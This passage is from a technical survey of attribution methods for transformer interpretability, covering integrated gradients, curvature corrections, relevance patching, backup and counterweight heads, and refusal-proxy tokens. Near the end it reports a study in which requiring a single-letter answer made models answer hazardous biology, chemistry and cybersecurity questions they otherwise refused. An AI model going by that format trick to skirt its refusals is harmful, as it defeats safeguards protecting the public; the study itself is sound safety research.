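(a − a_ref) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a_ref + α(a − a_ref)) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals m(a) − m(a_ref), the exact effect of the ablation. If a has many coordinates, their scores add up to that effect, a property called completeness.

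A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a finite number of points. For the sigmoid with a = 6 and a reference of 0, equally spaced points ending at 6 give the following estimates.

| Number of points | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| True effect | 0.50 |

This method is unnecessary for a single component, since one ablation gives the exact answer in one run. It is useful when many activations, such as all the neurons in a layer, are changed together, because the same runs give scores for all of them. But those scores divide up the effect of changing the whole group, so a neuron's score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

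Arora and colleagues point out that researchers use several formulas under this name. One popular version moves the input embeddings rather than the component's own activation, averages the component's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the component's activation. This goes wrong if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 10, and rises to 4 in the second, when the gradient is 1. Weighting each gradient by the change in activation during that step gives 0 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 4, while the popular version multiplies the average gradient of 5.5 by 4 and gives 22.

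Using more points takes more computation. Arora and colleagues used ten backward runs for integrated gradients, whereas a plain gradient needs one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes, gives 50 to 300 runs as the usual number for attribution to input tokens.

### Measuring the curvature

Another approach is to estimate the error itself. If δ is the change in a component's activation, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

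change in m = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the activation. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the middle term without ever building the matrix. They differentiate g · δ to get the vector Hδ, then take its dot product with δ. This takes about three times as much computation as a plain backward run, and each component needs its own calculation.

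One method saves time by scoring all the components with plain gradients first and correcting only the scores that look unreliable. It checks reliability by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the correction could be as large as the estimate itself.

For the sigmoid at x = 6, the reliability score is about 3, a clear sign that the linear estimate is unreliable. But adding the second-order term only raises the estimated drop from 0.015 to 0.06, when the true drop is 0.50. The curve is so flat at 6 that even its curvature there gives little information about the steep part. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. Five steps give an estimate of 0.49, which is closer than integrated gradients gets with ten points.

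On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error of plain attribution patching by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size.

They also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which would be much easier to compute, did not predict the error. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on the activation function alone was worse than no correction. Most of the error came from how later layers responded. This is consistent with the success of the softmax correction in AtP*, which applies to queries and keys, where a strongly curved function comes immediately after the activation.

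### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

In a GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error of attribution patching. Most of the errors on a prompt had the same sign, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts. A few exact measurements can therefore improve estimates for components that nobody has patched.

Guided-AP first patches a sample of components with high, medium and low scores. It then adds the median error in this sample to every unmeasured score. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, it adds 0.2, so the extreme error of 2.0 has no influence. Finally, it uses the remaining computation to exactly patch the components with the largest scores.

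On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the computation to patch the neurons with the largest scores. But because it adds the same number to every unmeasured score, it can't change their order. It improves the estimates of size without showing which unmeasured components the gradient ranked too low.

Guided-AP can use exact measurements from earlier prompts to learn a separate correction for each component, and these corrections can change the components' ranking. In a factual-recall task, they reduced the error in estimates of average effects by 75% to 79% without any patching on the new prompts. The researchers project that within a few thousand prompts, the method will save as much computation as the earlier measurements required.

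### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same two forward runs and one backward run as the plain method, but changes how the backward run passes through certain operations. The rules for these changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes AttnLRP. The score is (a − a_ref) · r, where r is the modified gradient.

| Operation | Rule in the backward run |
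|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| Activation function of the form x · φ(x) | Treat φ(x) as a constant |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product of two signals, as in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants (optional) |

The rule for activation functions deals with saturation. Many models use SiLU, which is x · σ(x). At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28 and its slope is zero, so with a plain gradient the input's score is zero. Holding σ(x) fixed at 0.22 makes the slope 0.22 and the score −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly the output at x minus the output at zero. With any other reference value the score is only an approximation, but a flat curve at x doesn't make it zero.

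The halving rule applies to gated MLPs, which multiply two signals computed from the same input. Doubling the input multiplies such a product by four, and more generally f(λx) = λ² f(x). Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1, as in the proof about normalisation, gives x · ∇f(x) = 2f(x), so activation times gradient counts the output twice. Arora and colleagues use this argument to justify the rule. Without the rule, the method would count a route through five such layers 32 times.

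But halving can be wrong for an individual component. Suppose one component supplies a signal of 2, another supplies 3, and the model multiplies them to get 6. Removing either component reduces the output to 0. Activation times the plain gradient gives each component a score of 6, which matches the effect of removing it. The halving rule gives each a score of 3, so the scores add up to the output, but each understates the effect of removing that component.

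Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. In each pair, one prompt swapped the two names, and the metric was the difference between the names' logits. The table gives correlations with exact patching for five of the models, with plain attribution patching on the left of each arrow and RelP on the right.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
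|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP improves on the plain gradient most for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Small, this is partly because the plain gradient gives an inaccurate score to the first MLP layer, which works almost as an extension of the token embeddings. The model has only 12 layers, so one wrong score for a layer with a large effect can greatly reduce the correlation. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, the plain gradient already had a correlation of 0.979, and RelP lowered it slightly.

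For Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP improved all three correlations but raised none above 0.63. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so doubling every score wouldn't change it. The table is therefore evidence that RelP identifies the right components in smaller models, but not that its scores are accurate in logits.

The researchers didn't freeze the attention weights in these experiments, so the gradient still passed through the softmax, and queries and keys would still have the saturation problem. Freezing the weights would remove the unreliable gradient, but it would also give queries and keys no credit.

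### A hundred neurons for verb agreement

RelP has also changed the evidence on whether neurons are a useful unit of explanation. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 "neurons" to account for half of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject, while about 100 sparse features accounted for most of it. Arora and colleagues found that much of this gap depends on how neurons are defined and scored.

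Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Each coordinate mixes contributions from many neurons, because each neuron adds a whole vector to the output. Arora and colleagues instead scored the activations inside the layer, where each neuron has its own value.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the activations of all the others to their averages. They then measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained on 40 new pairs.

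Using activations inside the layer instead of output coordinates made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse features. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and control was nearly perfect with about 200. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

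Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so these are very small sets. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons. The hundred neurons are the part of the MLP computation needed for the task, given everything attention does. They are not a complete mechanism, because the attention heads ran normally throughout.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

A newer method from the same family gives queries and keys some credit without using a second prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, describe it as carrying the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the model:

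1. Run the model once and save its activations.
2. Start with the target's unembedding vector at the end of the residual stream.
3. At each layer, working backwards, pass the vector through a linear version of the MLP and add the result to it. Then do the same with attention.
4. Take the dot product of each component's output with the vector that has reached that point.

The vector replaces the gradient, so the method is still a form of activation times gradient with a zero reference, but it divides credit differently. In a gated MLP, each of the two multiplied signals gets half the credit, as in RelP. In an attention head, half goes to the information the head moves, a quarter to its queries and a quarter to its keys.

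The mathematics does not determine these fractions. Jantsch and colleagues varied them and found that scoring input tokens worked best when 50% to 70% of the credit went to the information being moved, while scoring components worked best when only about 20% did. They used an even split for everything.

On Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked all the heads and neurons, then measured the probability of the right token with only the highest-ranked ones kept and with only those removed. If the ranking is good, the probability should stay high in the first test and drop sharply in the second. On factual prompts, the new method scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4, where 100 corresponds to the full model's probability. On the indirect-object task, the scores were 86.9 and 84.4, but simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. The comparison didn't include RelP,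 the new method's closest competitor.

They also patched all 1,024 attention heads in the same model on 200 indirect-object prompts. The patching effects had a correlation of 0.80 with the method's scores, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation across all heads was 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

The method is much faster than patching on long texts. A reading-comprehension dataset took 129 seconds instead of 5,371.

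Jantsch and colleagues explain the target's raw logit, so they miss components that help the target by lowering the logits of rival tokens. When there is a clear comparison token, this seems easy to improve by starting the backward pass from u_t − u_c instead of u_t.

### Components that need little correction

Plain activation times gradient works best on small components whose outputs go straight into the residual stream. Attention outputs are the clearest case. For these, the correlation between its estimates and exact patching was at least 0.88 in six of the eight models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, but lower in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B.

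The linear estimate also suits individual neurons if they are scored after the activation function. Ablating a neuron has the same effect whether its value is replaced just before or just after the function, but taking the gradient after it avoids the error from approximating that function as linear. Each neuron also usually changes the residual stream only a little, so the response of later layers is closer to proportional. The same reasoning applies to sparse features, which is consistent with the strong agreement between estimates and ablations in Claude 3 Sonnet.

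Plain gradients can also work well for ranking connections between components. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 on five tasks, using the benchmark on which 0 is a perfect match and random rankings score about 0.74. On average, the more elaborate methods did no better than plain gradients. Plain gradients and RelP both scored 0.08, and two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16.

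The plain score is least reliable for queries and keys, whole MLP layers and the entire residual stream. There are too many queries and keys to patch each one exactly, so the softmax correction is worth using for them. Exact patching is often practical for whole layers because there are few of them. In a 36-layer model, patching each MLP layer in turn, at all positions at once, takes only 36 forward runs per prompt.

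## Components whose scores do not match their importance

Some scores mislead even when the gradient is accurate. In GPT-2 small, three Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removed all three at once, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Judged by that change alone, the Name Movers would seem almost irrelevant to a task they normally perform.

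Changing the comparison tokens rarely solves this kind of problem. Subtracting an average logit removes a boost that is equal for every token, but these errors come from how components affect one another or from what a component does on every prompt.

### Outputs that later layers erase

All components add to the same residual stream, so it can fill up with information that later layers no longer need. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space by adding the negative of an earlier output. If an early head adds the vector w and a later one adds −w, their direct contributions are w · d and −w · d, where d is the direction that defines the logit difference. Both can be large, although together they have no direct effect on the output.

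This happens in gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers. Researchers tracked the output b of one head in the first layer by computing how much of it remained in the residual stream x:

(x · b) / (b · b)

A value of 1 means that all of b remains, and 0 means that none does. The value was about 1 after the head's own layer and stayed there through the second layer. It fell sharply at the third layer's attention, where six heads wrote in the opposite direction, with a combined median of −0.90 on the same scale. Subtracting b from the information that these heads copy stopped most of the erasure, so the heads were responding to b itself.

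The researchers then picked four prompts on which the first-layer head made a sizeable direct contribution to the model's prediction. One was "I went to university at Michigan", where the model preferred "State" to "University" by 1.89 logits. When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its contribution did not change, so the head can't have been responding to "Michigan". The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of other high-scoring heads.

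Across about 30,000 predictions, the early head's direct contribution had a correlation of −0.72 with the part of the six heads' contribution that came from erasing it. Its correlation with their whole contribution was only −0.16, probably because these heads also have other functions. Looking for pairs of components with opposite scores is therefore an unreliable way to find erasure.

Suppose the early head has a direct contribution of 2 and the later heads erase 90% of its output. The later heads' direct contributions then total −1.8, and the net effect is 0.2. Changing the comparison tokens changes d, but the later heads still cancel 90% of the contribution. Letting the gradient pass through the later heads helps, because it lowers the early head's score to 0.2. The later heads' scores still total −1.8, because removing those heads alone would leave the early head's output in place. One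 has to add their direct contributions to the early head's to see that they are cancelling its output and not independently lowering the target's logit.

An early output can also become irrelevant without being erased. To test for this, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) takes small two-layer models that sort numbers and deletes a component's output from the stream just after the next component has read it. Twelve models still gave the right answer after losing the first attention layer's output this way, and also after losing the first MLP's output once the second layer had used it. Five other models failed the test. In the 12 that passed, later layers rely heavily on the two early outputs, but the answer doesn't need their direct contributions.

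### Attention that moves to a duplicate

Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If an experimenter suppresses its attention to one, the softmax moves the weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In ordinary saturation, ablation reveals a large effect even though the gradient is close to zero. Here ablating either attention score has no effect, so ablation can't be used to check the gradient.

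Write r_j for the head's attention score for position j, s_j for the weight after the softmax, and c_j for the rate at which m changes with s_j. The gradient is

∂m/∂r_j = s_j (c_j − Σ_k s_k c_k)

The sum is the average of c over all positions, weighted by attention. A position therefore gets a large gradient only if its c differs from that of the other positions the head attends to. If two words each have an attention weight of 0.5 and c = 1, each gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Two words that supply the same vector have the same c for any logit difference, so the gradients stay at zero whichever comparison tokens are chosen.

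To find out how common this is, Edin and colleagues suppressed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. They measured the effect at the head's own output so that later components couldn't offset the change. In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They report similar results for other models.

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) runs the model normally but changes the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes the attention weights after dividing the attention scores by 2. Like RelP, it freezes the normalisation and halves the gradient of a product, including attention weights times values and queries times keys.

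Dividing the attention scores by 2 spreads the attention more evenly, so the average gives more weight to positions that the head mostly ignored. Suppose two duplicates have attention scores of 4 and c = 1, while a third word has an attention score of 0 and c = 0. The duplicates have weights of 0.495 each, and the right-hand side of the formula gives each of them 0.0045. With the scores halved, their weights are 0.468 each and the formula gives each of them 0.030, which is further from zero but still far below the effect of removing both.

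Edin and colleagues tested GIM mainly on input tokens. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured the average drop in the model's output as a fraction of its original value, so a higher number means a better ranking. The table gives some of the results on FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims.

| Model | Input times gradient | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | not tested | 0.42 |
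| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GIM does much better than the plain gradient but only slightly better than AttnLRP, and it isn't always the best method. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 on Gemma-2 2B. In a separate test on internal activations in Llama-3.2 1B, GIM clearly beat the other methods in the early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers.

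It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling self-repair. Freezing the normalisation and halving the gradients already helped substantially in every model. Softening the attention as well improved results further in most models but sometimes made them worse in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. They also chose the factor of 2 using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six evaluation datasets. They acknowledge that the softening changes the gradient in other ways, which may account for the gains. When a head attends strongly to several similar words, suppressing them together is a more direct test.

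### Backups and counterweights

The heads that take over from the Name Movers pose a harder problem, because a backup may contribute nothing until another component fails. In a toy model, a primary component outputs 4, a backup outputs max(0, 3 − primary), and m is their sum. In the ordinary run the backup outputs 0, and it has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a useless component that always adds 0 to m. Only removing the primary distinguishes the two, because the backup then outputs 3.

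Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail in this way, and propose measuring each head twice. They ablate a head in the intact model, ablate it again after removing the Name Movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. If v_j is the change in token j's logit and p_j its original probability, the size of an effect is the average over prompts of

Σ_j p_j (v_j − Σ_k p_k v_k)²

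The inner sum removes any shift common to all tokens, much as an average over comparison tokens does. Gong and colleagues then checked how well several rankings separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Ranking of heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
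| AtP* with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Gradient after removing the Name Movers | 0.767 |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing them | 0.941 |

Ordinary squared logit changes, without the probabilities or the subtraction, still gave 0.905. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states of the model, and little from how the measure treats the other tokens. The comparison also works with scores that take less compute: the change in AtP* scores reached 0.938, and the change in each head's direct contribution to the difference between the names reached 0.971. But the analyst has to know which primary components to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking averaged only 0.40.

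Whether a backup should get a nonzero score depends on what the score is for. Edin and colleagues compare redundant components to two soldiers who fire fatal shots at the same moment. Both are responsible, though either shot would have been enough. A dormant backup is more like a disease that would have killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand years later if nobody had shot him. On this view, zero is the right score for a backup when explaining a prediction, and the mistake is to treat the 0.28 from ablation as the Name Movers' importance. An engineer who wants to disable the behaviour still needs to know about the backups.

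Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the compensating components are dormant at all. They argue that many of them already oppose the signal in the ordinary run, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. Their model of a component's contribution is

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the experimenter removes the signal, and −1 when the experimenter reverses it. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the contribution is −2 in the ordinary run and +1 without the signal. To an experimenter who looks only at the change, the component appears to compensate for the missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

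The researchers tested this on four models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict, and they varied the signal in those neurons. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between reasonably well.

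Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for their effect on words related to truth or falsity, so the sample was not random. But in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

A signed score can detect a counterweight, which has a negative total effect, but not a dormant backup, which scores zero in the ordinary run. The low figures for intact-model scores in Gong and colleagues' table suggest that any such opposition is hard to pick out in practice. Backup and opposition may both occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup heads' response grew while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

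### Components that lower a logit

A method that discards negative scores can easily miss Counterweights and Negative Name Movers. Information Flow Routes, a method that traces a prediction back through the network, can't represent them. Its scores for input tokens are never negative and, as Chen and colleagues point out, don't depend on the target token. A signed method also misses these components if the analyst keeps only the highest scores.

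Jantsch and colleagues rebuilt Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on the indirect-object task by restoring components in order of score, highest first. When they had restored only a tiny fraction, the right name had more than 140% of the probability that the full model gives it. The probability then fell as they restored components that work against the right name. Selecting only the components that strengthen a behaviour can therefore exaggerate it, and a result above 100% is a sign that components that weaken it are missing.

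Jantsch and colleagues attribute the problem to explaining a logit instead of a probability, and give the Negative Name Movers as an example of what their method misses. That seems only partly right. A method that explains the correct name's logit can give a negative score to a head that lowers it, but misses heads that lower a rival's logit.

A head that only lowers a competing token's logit scores close to zero when the target token is compared with the average of the vocabulary. For example, if a head lowers only Mary's logit, by 2, its score for John is 2 when Mary is the comparison token, but only 2 / 50,257, or about 0.00004, when the comparison is the average logit over GPT-2's vocabulary.

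*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced each head's output with its average to find the head that most supported the correct name over the repeated one in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. From the last position, the selected heads attended to the second occurrence of the repeated name with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, respectively. This is consistent with the heads lowering that name's logit, but attention alone doesn't prove that they do.

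Ablation can confirm that a negative score reflects real suppression. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that places digits in a sudoku-like grid. Some of the model's heads make negative direct contributions to the logits of digits already present in a particular column or box. Replacing one of these heads with its mean output raised the logits it appeared to suppress by 0.94 and lowered a set of control logits by only 0.11. The small change in the control logits rules out a general disturbance of the output.

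### Components that are active on every prompt

Chen and colleagues found that parts of GPT-2 small's first layer score highly whether or not the model is doing the task under study. They traced credit backwards from heads in the indirect-object circuit, then repeated this on matched control prompts where no name occurs twice, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". They recorded each component's coverage, meaning how often it appeared among the sources of a head's input.

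On the control prompts, the components in layers 2 to 6 that Wang and colleagues had linked to the task lost 30 to 70 percentage points of coverage, and those in layers 7 and 8 lost about 15 points. The strongest other components lost at most 19 points. In layer 0, the first layer, neither group changed much.

The table shows five heads that feed the S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. The first number in a head's name is its layer.

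| Head | Known role in the task | Share of credit, task → control | Coverage, task → control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 4.39% → 0.21% | 96.5% → 55.5% |
| 5.5 | Induction (helps detect the repeat) | 3.01% → 0.25% | 95.0% → 57.2% |
| 1.8 | None | 6.15% → 7.71% | 99.5% → 100% |
| 0.11 | None | 13.86% → 14.40% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 10.82% → 14.65% | 100% → 100% |

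Head 0.11 looks more than three times as important as head 3.0 on the task prompts alone, but the control prompts reverse that conclusion. Head 1.8, in layer 1, behaves like head 0.11, so leaving out layer 0 would not remove every such component.

A component's share of the credit can change much more than its coverage does. For one S-Inhibition head that feeds the Name Movers, coverage fell only from 100% to 91%, but the head's share of the credit fell by 59%.

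A component that scores high on the control prompts may still be useful. Head 0.1 belongs to the known circuit, yet its score is no lower when there is no repeated name to detect. The control shows only that the head's high score is not evidence of a role in this task. An always-active component may also be vital to the model in general. Chen and colleagues found that cutting off the embeddings from the MLP layers in the Pythia models severely worsened predictions on ordinary text.

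Chen and colleagues subtracted the average logit, or used the difference between two names, but this did not remove these components, because a component can favour one token over another on every prompt. The fixed bias towards "John" in GPT-2 small is an example. The remedy is again a matched control prompt, which provides either the reference activation or a score to subtract. The inert "Yes" features in the study of injected thoughts needed a similar comparison.

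Some tasks have no suitable control. Chen and colleagues had this problem with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32, so they left layer-0 components and the embeddings out of the ranking. The highest-ranked member of each group known to matter had been between 4th and 10th place, and moved up to between 2nd and 4th. Leaving these components out makes the ranking easier to read, but it would also hide a layer-0 component that mattered for the task.

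For attention heads, another option is to compare positions within a single prompt. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* does this for questions whose answer depends on one sentence in a long text. Some heads made large direct contributions to the right answer's logit, but mostly by attending to other parts of the text. Replacing these heads with their mean output hurt performance no more than replacing random heads. Other heads also made large direct contributions, but from the relevant sentence, and replacing them sharply reduced performance.

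### Selections that grow too large

Errors in individual scores add up when an analyst chooses a set of components by rank. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it, one symbol at a time. They looked for which of the encoder's roughly 117 heads and MLP blocks lead the model to write a given symbol, such as "sin".

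One study ranked the components by how much patching out each one lowered a symbol's logit. It then patched out every component and restored them in order of rank. For "sin", restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model performed adequately only after nearly all of them were restored. An evolutionary search over whole sets found a working set of 57 components. A simpler procedure, which removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that does little harm, found a working set of 56.

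van Breda and Acar call their ranking "direct logit attribution", but it is not the projection onto unembedding vectors that usually goes by that name. It measures the total effect of patching out a single component. Their result is therefore not evidence against direct contributions or gradients in particular. It shows that even exact measurements of individual effects can be a poor guide to which components work together.

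Redundancy is one possible reason. Suppose either of two components can supply a signal that the answer requires. Patching out only one changes nothing, so both rank near the bottom, and a set built from the top of the ranking won't work until it includes almost every component. Averaging over comparison tokens can't help, because the measured effect is zero for every token. The experiments don't show whether this happened in the formula model.

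Searching over sets of components avoids the problem, but it takes much more computation and doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The evolutionary search explicitly rewards small sets, so its good results on size are expected. Its 28 sets still ranged from 47 to 91 components, and only 13 passed all of the researchers' tests. The sizes also depend on how much performance loss the researchers accepted.

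A ranking can also be wrong because of a mistake in the ablation code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of setting a head to zero in a model with 144 heads. The incorrect way zeroes part of the attention layer's output, after the layer has mixed the heads together. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. With the correct code, the top five heads had much larger effects than random heads or heads from the same layers, but the evidence that these heads were specific to the task was still weak.

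## When one token stands for a behaviour

Logit attribution explains why a model favoured one token, but researchers often want to explain a behaviour, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a false claim. They usually pick a token as a stand-in for the behaviour, such as "Sorry" for refusing or "A" for agreeing in a multiple-choice question, and explain that token's logit. They then credit the behaviour to the components that raise the token.

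This can go wrong even when the token predicts the behaviour well. Suppose a model starts 60% of its replies with "I" and 40% with "Here". It refuses in 90% of the replies that start with "I" and in 5% of the others, so it refuses 56% of the time. Three components could have these effects:

| What the component does | Change in the probability of "I" | Change in the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 10% of all replies from "Here" to "I", followed by the usual mix of continuations | +10 points | +8.5 points |
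| Moves 10% of all replies from "Here" to "I'd be happy to" | +10 points | −0.5 points |
| Turns half of the refusals that start with "I" into "I can help" | 0 | −27 points |

A score based on "I" would rank the first two components equally and miss the third, which has by far the largest effect on refusal. If s is the first token of the reply, then

P(refusal) = Σ_s P(s) P(refusal | s)

A first-token score estimates how a component changes P(s), but not how it changes P(refusal | s), which depends on what the model writes after s.

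### Openings that usually lead to a refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines a measure of refusal that several later papers have adopted. The measure is the log-odds of the summed probabilities of a small set of opening tokens, so it can be computed without generating or reading a reply. For Gemma 2B, the set contains a single token. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same formula for models that handle both images and text, and gives "Sorry" and "I" as examples of opening tokens.

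In a test in *SDialog* (2025), a model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to plainly harmful requests. For plainly harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. This suggests that "I" can stand for refusal when requests are clearly one or the other. But in a conversation about someone's personal problems, many helpful replies also start with "I".

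A longer opening is more specific. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the log-probability of "I can't", and reports a check of this measure against 11,000 labelled replies. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, but the measure ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only about 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. The labels also counted as refusals replies that changed the subject or answered only part of the question, and a model can do either without writing "I can't".

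The researchers had to add the probabilities of two spellings of "I can't", which use different apostrophe characters. Each spelling is three tokens long, and only the last token differs. "I can help" starts with the same first two tokens, so a score for either of those tokens can't distinguish helping from refusing.

### Answer letters

Asking a multiple-choice question can change the behaviour being studied, although it seems to avoid these problems because each possible answer is a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. With the options, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten attempts without them, and they answered those questions about as accurately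 as the others. The suppression came from the instruction to reply with a letter, wherever it appeared in the prompt.

The researchers then ranked Llama's attention heads by their summed direct contributions to the logits of A, B, C and D. Ablating the top ten lowered the right letter's probability from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of a typical refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had very little effect. Heads that push the model towards answering with a letter therefore also make refusal less likely, though refusal remained unlikely even after the ablation and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

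The choice of comparison tokens matters here because subtracting the average of the other three letters, as in the spelling task, would remove the general push towards letters that helps to suppress refusal.

The letter may also differ from the answer the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) tested whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the choice in the model's generated text. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Newer models may be more consistent, and the same test is easy to run on the model under study.

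### Effects that follow the letter

If a component raises "C" when C means "expected", it could be responding to the meaning or to the letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing what the letters meant. They studied activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream to push the model towards an answer, but the same ambiguity affects attribution scores.

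Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The researchers built a direction by taking the residual stream just before the answer and averaging the differences between matched scenarios with two different labels. In this step, the answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

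They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. Suppose a direction was built to push from taboo to expected, which meant from A to C in the original prompts. In the new prompts, A means expected, B taboo and C normal. The direction should raise A relative to B if it encodes the meaning, or C relative to A if it encodes the letter. The table gives the average changes in log-probability differences across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length.

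| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

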